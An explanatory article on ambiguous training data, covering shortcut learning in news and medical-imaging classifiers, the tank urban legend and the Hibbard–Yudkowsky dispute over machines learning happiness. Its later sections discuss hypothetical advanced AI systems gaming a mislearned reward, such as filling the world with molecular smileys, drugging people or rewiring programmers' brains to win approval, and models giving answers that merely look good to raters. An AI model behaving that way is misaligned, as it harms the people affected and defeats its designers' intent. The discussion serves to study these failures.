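# Ambiguous training data: how AI systems learn unintended categories from labelled examples

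## What it means for labelled examples to be ambiguous

Labelled examples are ambiguous when several rules account for every label but disagree about other inputs that matter. A system trained on such examples still learns one of those rules, and the designers cannot tell from the training data whether it is the one they intended. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "underspecification". People who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have called it "inductive ambiguity". The result can be harmless, as when a photo sorter sorts by colour but its makers wanted it to sort by kind. Writers on alignment worry about more serious cases, in which designers use labels to convey what people value.

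### Learning a rule from labels

Supervised learning is the usual way to get a computer to sort things that nobody can define in code, such as photographs of cats. People collect inputs (photographs, sentences, X-rays), give each one a label, which is the answer they want, and run a program that searches for a rule matching the labels. A rule assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that never came up in training. But the labels constrain the rule only for the labelled inputs, so the program has to extrapolate to all the others.

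D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the standard formal version. A rule is a function f from inputs to labels, and the learner picks f from a class F of functions that its design allows. The examples come from a source called the training distribution P. Training searches for the f with the smallest average error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(X) when the label is Y, and the average is over examples from P. For a held-out test, the designers set aside part of the collection before training, often a fifth, and afterwards count how many of those labels the rule gets right. A good score is evidence about how the rule will do on further inputs from the same source, but not on inputs from elsewhere. Researchers call it distribution shift when the inputs met in use differ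 from those in training.

The consistent set is the set of all rules the learner could adopt that fit the training labels equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules with about the same error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds a condition by counting only the ways of fitting the data that also give different predictions on inputs from another distribution. This condition is useful because two rules that agree on every input the system will ever receive are the same for practical purposes.

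### Red fruit

Suppose someone shows a learner a strawberry, a red apple and a cherry, all labelled "yes", and a carrot labelled "no". The example follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015) whether such a list stands for "red fruits" or "red objects".

If the learner describes each object by two features, whether it is red and whether it is a fruit, there are only four kinds of object: red fruit, fruit of another colour, red things that are not fruit, and things that are neither. A rule has to give each kind a "yes" or a "no", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules before training. The strawberry, the apple and the cherry are all red fruit, so together they fix only one answer. The carrot fixes the answer for things that are neither. No example covers fruit of another colour or red things that are not fruit, so 2² = 4 rules still fit the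 examples.

| Rule | Strawberry, apple, cherry | Carrot | Banana | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fruit | yes | no | yes | no |
| Red and fruit | yes | no | no | no |
| Red or fruit | yes | no | yes | yes |

The banana and the fire engine are discriminating examples because the four remaining rules classify them differently, so labelling either one eliminates some of the rules. If the designers label the banana "yes", only "fruit" and "red or fruit" remain. If they label it "no", only "red" and "red and fruit" remain. A "yes" for the fire engine would leave "red" and "red or fruit". Each label halves the set, and the two together leave one rule. Labelling a raspberry "yes" would eliminate nothing, because it is a "yes" under all four rules.

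*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states the general test for ambiguity, from the information theorist Thomas Cover. A new point is ambiguous if the learner could put it on either side of the boundary and still fit all the old labels.

The number of rules that fit the examples depends on which rules the learner can consider. If it can use only one feature at a time, just two rules fit, "red" and "fruit", and a label for the banana would be enough to choose between them. This restriction helps only if the intended rule is one of the two. If the designers meant "red and fruit", they would label the banana "no", and the learner would settle on "red" and wrongly put the fire engine in the same category as the strawberries.

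The number of rules that fit the labels grows quickly as features are added. If the description also includes whether an object is edible, there are eight kinds of object. The labels still cover only two of them, because all four training objects are edible, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. In general, n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ kinds of object, and labels that cover k of them leave 2 to the power (2ⁿ − k) rules. With ten features and two kinds covered, that number has 308 digits. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary combinations that no practical learner would choose, because every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the rules that fit, commonly for simple ones. Ambiguity causes trouble when more than one of the fitting rules is natural enough for a learner to choose. Yudkowsky accordingly defines an inductive ambiguity as a case where more than one simple concept fits the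 data, even if one of them is much simpler than the others.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more examples doesn't remove the ambiguity if every new object belongs to a kind that already has a label. The designers could add ten thousand raspberries, redcurrants, parsnips and potatoes, and the consistent set would still contain the same four rules. A held-out test wouldn't rule any of them out either. If the designers set aside two thousand of the ten thousand and trained on the rest, all four rules would score 100% on the test, including the three that the designers did not mean.

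Real collections are rarely that pure and may include a few examples that distinguish the intended rule from a wrong one. Suppose one object in a thousand is a banana. A test on 100 objects will contain no bananas about 90% of the time. A test on 2,000 objects will contain about two. A wrong rule that misclassifies both will still score 99.9%, which few people would investigate.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, encountered this problem with 10,083 Urdu news articles that journalists had labelled real or fake. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, apparently because genuine breaking news tends to come as short wire dispatches. Haroon trained a language model on four fifths of the articles, and it reached an F1 score of 0.929 on the rest (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). He then tested the model on a second Urdu collection, in which both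 real and fake articles average 160 to 170 words. It marked 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake, although about half were real. A rule like "long articles are fake" would produce the same result. The two collections also differ in subject matter, with more politics in one and more cricket and film in the other, so length may not be the whole cause. But a model trained on the second collection, where real and fake articles are similar in length, still scored 0.771 on the first, so the difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain such a complete failure.

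A widely used English collection of news articles has a similar flaw. It combines 21,417 articles from a single news agency with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the labels fit "true or false" and "agency or not" about equally well. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a small language model on this collection. The model reached an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from its training topics. On other topics its F1 was 0.689, after a correction for the different mix of real and fake articles. On an independently built set of political claims, it did little better than chance at ranking false claims above true ones. More data of the same kind helped little, since a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.933 with only 543 labelled articles and 0.981 with the full training set.

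The news collections are a less clear example of ambiguity than the fruit. Whether a story is true often depends on facts outside its text, so a text classifier may be unable to learn the intended rule, and using house style then raises its score. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural, because a model needs the wrong feature to get the best possible score on data like the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) similarly defines a "spurious" feature as one that carries information about the label in training that the "core" feature lacks, but carries none in use. Redness does not meet that definition, because colour adds no information about the labels of the four training objects once one knows which of them are fruit.

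In the pure case, the learner could adopt the intended rule without scoring any lower on the test, and chance can determine whether it does. D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting point. The resulting models had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently when tested under other conditions. This happened in all the areas they tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

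### Wrong labels, unclear inputs, divided annotators

Ambiguous training data is easy to confuse with data that has other faults, such as labelling mistakes. Suppose an annotator marks the cherry "no" by mistake. The cherry and the strawberry are both red and both fruit, but they now have different labels, so no rule based on those two features fits all the examples. When data is ambiguous, more than one rule fits.

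The remedies also differ. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) addresses the concern that models trained on noisy or inconsistent labels will fit the noise and do poorly on new data. A language model labelled texts for distorted patterns of thinking five times, and the researchers accepted only labels that recurred in at least four runs. The strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot would all pass this filter, but the same four rules would still fit them.

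An input can also be unclear in itself, like a blurred photograph that might show a cherry or a red button. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". Someone asked whose phone it was would understand the task, but the sentence lacks the information to answer. The paper's own subject is task ambiguity, which arises when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or the labelled examples. A learner shown a clear photograph of a banana faces this problem if nothing has settled whether bananas belong in the category.

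Annotators may also disagree. A cook and a botanist may label a tomato differently, each with their own reasons. Such disagreement is normal in some fields. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) sorts examples from GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for the emotions they express, by how many different labels the annotators gave. Of these examples, 1,434 have a single label and 5,133 have two or more. This disagreement is visible in the counts, but examples can be ambiguous even when annotators agree on every label. If five annotators have "red" in mind and five others have "fruit", all ten will still agree about the strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

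### Known and hidden ambiguity

Checks for mistaken labels, blurred pictures and split votes cover only the examples already collected. Ambiguity comes from missing examples, so finding it takes some idea of what might be missing. Designers who have written down "red" and "fruit" as the features that count can list the four combinations, see that two have no examples, and photograph a banana to fill one of them. Once they know about the ambiguity, removing it is mostly a matter of cost. They may choose to leave it if the system will only ever sort red fruit from root vegetables, since all four rules will then work equally well.

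A hidden ambiguity is one that the designers have not noticed. In the fruit example, edibility could easily be one, because hardly anyone would think to record that a strawberry and a carrot can both be eaten, or to include a wax apple among the pictures. People struggle to spot such gaps because the intended category seems obvious to them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gave an example in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. People know that wild cats are cats, but a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs may be unable to infer this.

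Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the point to systems that learn human values from labelled outcomes. Designers might give high ratings to real cases of human happiness and low ratings to pointless suffering, but never think to include low-rated examples of mechanical figures that imitate happiness. Soares warned that a training set may miss relevant dimensions even if it covers every one the designers can think of.

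Having the system ask about everything the data leaves open would not solve the problem either, because any finite training set leaves countless questions open and almost none of them matter. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The definition of ambiguous training data therefore has to refer to inputs that matter, and deciding which ones do requires a judgement about the system's use that can't be read from the labels.

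### Where the name comes from

The alignment literature on the problem began at MIRI. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed "ambiguity identification" among the open technical problems in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. They asked how to identify the dimensions that the training data neglects, given a training set and a model of the world. They wanted systems that would find such dimensions and ask their operators about them. Soares's 2015 paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, treats the subject under the heading "Unforeseen Inductions", which opens with the story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that ambiguity identification was already a classic question in research on how people learn concepts.

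Yudkowsky's page, published in April 2015 on the collaborative reference site Arbital, used the terms "inductive ambiguities" and "ambiguous inductions". He wanted the system to refer such cases to its user because the data needed to resolve them automatically is missing. A commenter on Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of a new image, so the problem is more one of motivation than of inference. The reply was that a system still learning from examples what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot presuppose that ability each time it faces a basic induction. This reply holds for a learner that starts from labels alone, but has less force against one that already knows a good deal about people before it sees any labelled examples.

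In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made "inductive ambiguity identification" the first of eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They credited the phrase to Soares and Fallenstein, whose 2014 agenda has the heading without the word "inductive". They also noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, another 2016 research agenda, called a very similar problem "robustness to distributional change".

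## The tank story and the smiling-faces dispute

The tank detector in Soares's paper comes from a story that AI researchers have told for decades. Yudkowsky retold it in 2008 while criticising the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to give a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) a learned sense of human happiness. Nobody has found the tank detector or built Hibbard's machine, but the story and the proposal together started a long argument about whether a system that understands its designers could still act on the wrong category.

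### The tank detector

In the version Yudkowsky told in *Magical Categories* (2008), the US Army wants to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers) on half of each set and test it on the rest, and it gets every test photograph right. The Pentagon then tries it on other photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

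In this story, "tank" and "cloudy day" both fit every training label. The held-out photographs came from the same outings, so they could not distinguish the two rules either. A photograph of a tank in sunshine would have done so, but the researchers had none.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected published versions of the story going back to 1992 and looked for the experiment behind them. The tellers include the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who wrote together, as well as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Blay Whitby, who wrote an introductory book on AI. Their versions differ on which feature the network used to tell the photos apart and on how the mistake was discovered.

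| Teller | Pictures with tanks | Pictures without tanks | How the mistake came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Sunny day | Cloudy day | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Cloudy days | Sunny days | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | One roll of film | Another roll, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
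| Whitby, 2012 | Morning | Afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a sand dune hid the tank completely |

In other versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. Soares credits the Dreyfus brothers but has the tanks out on the cloudy day, while they had them out on the sunny day. Yudkowsky has told it both ways, with the tanks out in the sun on a 2015 Arbital page and on the cloudy day elsewhere.

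Branwen points out that in some versions of the story, the network already fails on the photographs held back from training, which suggests that it had memorised its examples. Those versions don't describe ambiguous data, because a network that had learned "cloudy day" would pass that test. The Dreyfus brothers understood the difference. They wrote that one could as easily say the network had used another definition of the category from the start, and that the new pictures only revealed it.

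Branwen found no original report. Writers who give a source mostly cite the Dreyfus brothers or someone more recent, and the citations lead no further back. The brothers called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

The earliest trace of the tank story comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who emailed Yudkowsky in 2013 about a meeting he recalled in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier. A speaker described a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin responded that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had checked this.

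Branwen thinks the speaker may have been presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the system would have had trouble using the shortcut Fredkin suspected. In Branwen's account, people who repeated Fredkin's question gradually turned it into a finding, and secrecy kept the researchers from correcting them.

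Branwen concludes that the story as usually told is an urban legend. The link to Kanal and Randall is a conjecture, and the failed search doesn't rule out that some forgotten military project made the mistake. But in fifty years of retelling, no one has produced a name, date or report for the failure, so anyone who cites it as an event is relying on hearsay.

### The husky and the wolf

In a more recent story, a network learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The story does have a source, *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), but the researchers trained a bad classifier on purpose to find out whether people would notice.

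They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then fitted a simple statistical classifier to features from an early layer of an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

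The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. The two mistakes were on discriminating examples, a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Even so, 10 students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The researchers next marked the parts of each picture that had most influenced the prediction and showed the students the pictures again. This time 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

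The group was small, and no comparison group simply looked at the pictures twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. The first round is still informative, because more than a third of the students trusted the classifier even though they knew the subject and had the discriminating examples in front of them.

Retellings soon left out that the researchers had arranged the failure. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that presents the classifier as an ordinary network that went wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues also reported a much less famous failure that nobody had staged. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects.

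### Teaching a machine to recognise happiness

In a proposal published in 2001, Hibbard suggested that engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as a basic emotional value, so that the more intelligent machines would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

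In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this as an example of technical failure. He told the tank story and asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence that valued whatever the network recognised might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

Hibbard (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that he had never proposed the kind of neural network in the Army story and had revised the idea in 2004. His main objection was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by microscopic smileys. His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's machine had to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley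 from a face.

Yudkowsky's reply of 12 June 2006 distinguished telling two pictures apart from sorting them into the classes the user wants, which Hibbard had treated as one ability. The first is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether the pixels differ. The second is harder because the pixels don't determine which classes the user wants. Yudkowsky imagined someone who wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and ended up with a network that recognised tanks. That person would think the network stupid, although the Army would have called the same result a success. Even a network the size of a planet could make the same mistake if it were trained on the same examples.

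*Magical Categories* repeats this argument with an invented data set. The training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and a mixture of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The system later encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies and two molecular smileys. A rule that counts only the human smile as positive fits all the training labels, and so does a rule that also counts the molecular smileys. Yudkowsky also counted the possibilities for a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, so there are 2 to the power 2^65,536 ways of dividing them into positive and negative. The calculation is the same as for the fruit, but with 65,536 yes-or-no features. Which rule the system learns therefore depends almost entirely on its inductive bias.

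In his email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard accepted the distinction and gave a better answer than his first. He wrote that people agree closely about what counts as a human and depend on such agreement whenever they talk to each other. A capable learner rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. His 2004 version worked this way, in that human agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, and that idea would shape everything else the machine did.

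Continued correction can rule out an unintended category that a fixed set of labels leaves open, because people can say no if the machine asks them about molecular smileys before making any. But the machine also has to learn what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that the revised machine might build tiny speakers that chirped approval, which would fit the training data for "people agree" as well as the smileys fit the data for "people are happy". Hibbard's revision therefore depends on the machine asking real people before it acts.

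*Magical Categories* also describes a failure unrelated to ambiguity, in which the designers choose the wrong category. Suppose Hibbard had conveyed exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. According to Yudkowsky, the machine would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better training examples of smiles would not fix this, because the system would have learned the labelled category correctly, while the designers wanted people to be happy.

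Soares states in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. Hibbard acknowledged a different error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), which was that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still called the smiley claim mistaken and added that his admission had made it moot. By then he had replaced the proposal with a new paper. He recalled in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) that the new paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI.

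In both the error he conceded and the one he denied, the machine changes something the designers took for granted, such as what a person is like or what is doing the smiling, because the change makes the reward easier to get.

### Number, size and moral worth

Soares's version of the smile example explains why a machine would look for such changes. He describes possible outcomes by how many human-shaped objects show signs of happiness, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, the objects that look happy are people, about two metres tall and morally important. Size and moral worth hardly vary in examples drawn from that experience, so a machine can learn almost nothing from those examples about what to do when either changes.

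Suppose the learned rule scores an outcome only by the number of happy-looking objects, and the machine has 70 tonnes of material. That is enough for 1,000 adults of 70 kilograms each, or for 70 million figures of one gram. The highest-scoring plan therefore uses the smallest object that the rule still counts as happy-looking. Small objects raise the score only because they leave material for more objects. The plan also produces little or nothing of moral worth, since the smallest device that can imitate a smile has little or none.

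Soares compares this to linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the score and the limits are all straight-line relationships. If a best plan exists, one can always be found at a corner of the region of allowed plans, where some quantities have reached their limits. Soares presents this as an analogy and does not prove anything about learned rules. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system optimising some variables will "often" set the others to extreme values. This does not always happen, because the argument depends on a trade-off. If size had no effect on the number of objects, changing it would not improve the machine's score. A rule that gave lower scores to anything unlike its training examples could also have its best point well inside the familiar region.

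Ambiguous training data is more dangerous when a system acts on what it has learned than when it only classifies. A photo classifier that has learned the wrong category for smiles makes mistakes only when someone gives it an unusual picture. A system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome also considers unfamiliar outcomes it could bring about, and it will favour one of them if it scores higher under the unintended category than the familiar cases do.

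Soares describes a similar result in a much simpler system, from an experiment by Bird and Layzell. An evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillating circuit, but on the real hardware it produced a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm selected circuits by score and had no labelled examples, so the experiment supports the point about search but is not evidence about learned categories.

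People often respond to such cases by adding rules, but Soares doubts that this can work. Each rule blocks one way to get a high score without changing how the score is calculated. If designers require real humans, the machine may drug those humans. If the designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

### Would a superintelligence know better?

Loosemore (2014) defends Hibbard's first objection more fully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that its designers can make mistakes. If they told it that they had not meant it to fill the world with smileys, it would have strong evidence that its goals were faulty. In his view, the scenario makes sense only if the machine then answers "I don't care", which he considers incoherent in anything that deserves to be called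 intelligent.

Yudkowsky had earlier replied to this kind of argument that it treats the machine as a spirit that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' errors. Any such correction must also be coded, and the programmers may get that code wrong too. An instruction to satisfy the programmers might lead the machine to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check its plans with people would rewire them before asking. It could do so if it treats their approval as just one more thing to maximise, but a requirement to ask before every action would rule it out.

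Despite the tone of the exchange, Soares agrees with Loosemore that a superintelligence could work out what its designers meant, but he denies that this would compel it to act accordingly. He compares this to people using contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. So Soares would expect, by default, the reply that Loosemore finds incoherent. Loosemore instead proposes a design in which many weak constraints jointly settle each decision, as he believes they do in humans, so that no single learned score can override the rest. This might make a crude mistake less likely, but he doesn't show how labelled examples would give the constraints the right content.

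Hibbard's 2001 plan is vulnerable to Soares's reply because engineers build the simple recogniser first and fix it in place before the machine becomes intelligent. What the machine later learns about people adds to its general knowledge, but the plan has no step for using that knowledge to update the recogniser. When Hibbard answered in 2006 that the recogniser would exceed human accuracy, he was defending a better plan than the one he had published.

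### What language models know

Today's language models strengthen the objection. When asked whether molecular smileys would count as human happiness, they give the intended answer, although nobody has had to label examples of molecular smileys for them. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem "is one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundary of a category like "good". Language models have learned many such boundaries from ordinary text. In the same post, he ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Neural networks have since become central to the strongest chess programs, usually combined with search.

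Yudkowsky's count of possible rules is still correct, but it helps very little in predicting which rule a given learner will adopt. A model trained on a wide range of text can use a few labels to pick out a concept it already has, which is far easier than building the concept from labelled examples of three smiles and a boat. The smiley case is also an easy test, because people have discussed it online since 2006 and a model's training text may include the answer.

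A correct answer also does not show which rule the model follows. Suppose people rate a model's responses and training favours the responses they rate highly. The ratings fit the rule "give good answers", but in most cases they also fit "give answers that look good to the rater". A model following either rule would answer that molecular smileys are not happiness, because a rater would mark down the opposite answer. Distinguishing the two rules therefore requires cases in which a bad answer looks good to the rater. Researchers have measured how well language models infer an intended task from ambiguous examples, but a model following either rule could score highly on such a test.

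The knowledge is still useful, because designers can describe the intended category to such a model in words and ask it which cases their examples leave open. This only helps if the model also acts on the category it has understood, which it must be trained to do separately.

### The exchange under the Arbital page

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was the commenter under Yudkowsky's Arbital page who called ambiguity a problem of motivation more than of inference. An archived copy of the page includes his name and that of Anna Salamon, who wrote only that the term gave her a helpful handle on an idea she already had. It does not include the name of the person who answered Christiano.

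Christiano proposed building systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they should stop and ask. In the last comment on Yudkowsky's page, the commenter accepted the reply that a system still learning what a "user" is cannot rely on this. The commenter added that easier inferences made early can guide harder ones made later, but that the designers then have to think hard about how this bootstrapping works and how far they trust the lowest levels.

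The exchange predates large language models, which now make most of the early inferences without anyone's labels. This favours Christiano's view that inference is the lesser problem. But it also means that the lowest levels, the subject of the last comment's warning, come from a training process that designers only partly understand.

### From possible to common

An invented story can show that a failure is possible if each of its steps is sound. The tank story needs only two rules that fit the same photographs and a learner that prefers the wrong one. Ribeiro and colleagues showed with 20 pictures that this can happen with a real classifier. The tank story, which people repeat because it is funny, doesn't help measure how often it happens. That would require examining many classifiers built in good faith and counting those that had learned an unintended category.

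Branwen thinks the tank story makes the problem look more common than it is. If it were common, he argues, people could cite many real systems that turned out to be useless instead of a fictional one from the 1960s. He points to an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier scored 57% on images from the collection it was trained on and 36% on images from another, so it got clearly worse but did not fail completely. He adds that a modern network would probably not make the mistake in the story, because engineers now routinely even out the brightness of training images or vary it at random.

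Those precautions work against brightness because engineers already know to worry about it. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The classifier did surprisingly well, but it was using the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day. Dietterich found this out only because he looked at a map of the image regions the classifier relied on. Without that map, the project would have counted as a success, so other cases like it have probably gone unnoticed, though no one knows how many.

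## Medical and other real classifiers found to use the wrong feature

Dietterich noticed the bubbles in his insect pictures by chance, but medical researchers have searched for such features deliberately, and most of the well-documented cases come from medicine. Besides signs of disease, an X-ray contains many traces of the hospital where it was taken, such as the make of the scanner, the technician's markers, and the tubes and wires used in treatment. A classifier may rely on any of these that match the labels well enough.

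Most of these audits report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The drain beside the collapsed lung

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. Most of the patients labelled "pneumothorax" already had a drain, so many of those labels fit both "collapsed lung" and "chest drain".

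Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, audited a network trained on this collection. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no drain beside them. He then marked which test images contained a drain, and the team scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The problem was hard to see in the overall figure because 80% of the test cases had drains. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

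A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the network relies on drains. The team also audited a network that detects hip fractures, which found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, because subtle fractures are hard to see. X-rays with drains also had better labels, which could explain part of the gap between X-rays with and without drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a pneumothorax classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large model for medical images. On a balanced test set, the classifier was overconfident in one drain group and underconfident in the other, as one would expect if the drain affected the score.

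### Recognising the hospital

A classifier can also rely on where an X-ray was taken. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

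A rule that ignores the lungs can achieve much of the 0.931 AUC. In the combined collection, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the pictures without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture. Given a random pneumonia case and a random picture without pneumonia, it will rank them correctly about 73% of the time, tie them 25% of the time and reverse them 2% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested a rule of this kind and measured 0.861.

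Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell where an X-ray came from, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. One possible clue is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left or right, since its style differs between hospitals. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided X-rays into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

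The pneumonia network's results at each hospital suggest that it used the patient's hospital to make predictions. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients from the same hospital, and the network's AUC fell to 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Networks trained on only one hospital's data did about as well at that hospital, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH.

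Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the trained network scored 0.739 on held-out pictures and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on held-out pictures and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 doesn't depend on them.

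Training and using a network in one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department images from ward images without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the department could serve as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers had already studied the data closely, but they learned only later, from looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one scanner stored its images with inverted colours.

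### Two sources of COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained classifiers to detect the disease using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. In such data, "has COVID-19" and "comes from the first source" both fit every label, as "contains a tank" and "was taken on a cloudy day" do in the tank story.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed one of these data sets and trained networks on it as the published studies had. The positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH collection. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did not narrow the gap, and it persisted when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as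 positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

To find out which features the networks used, the team made heatmaps of the regions that most influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The team then edited these features. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more.

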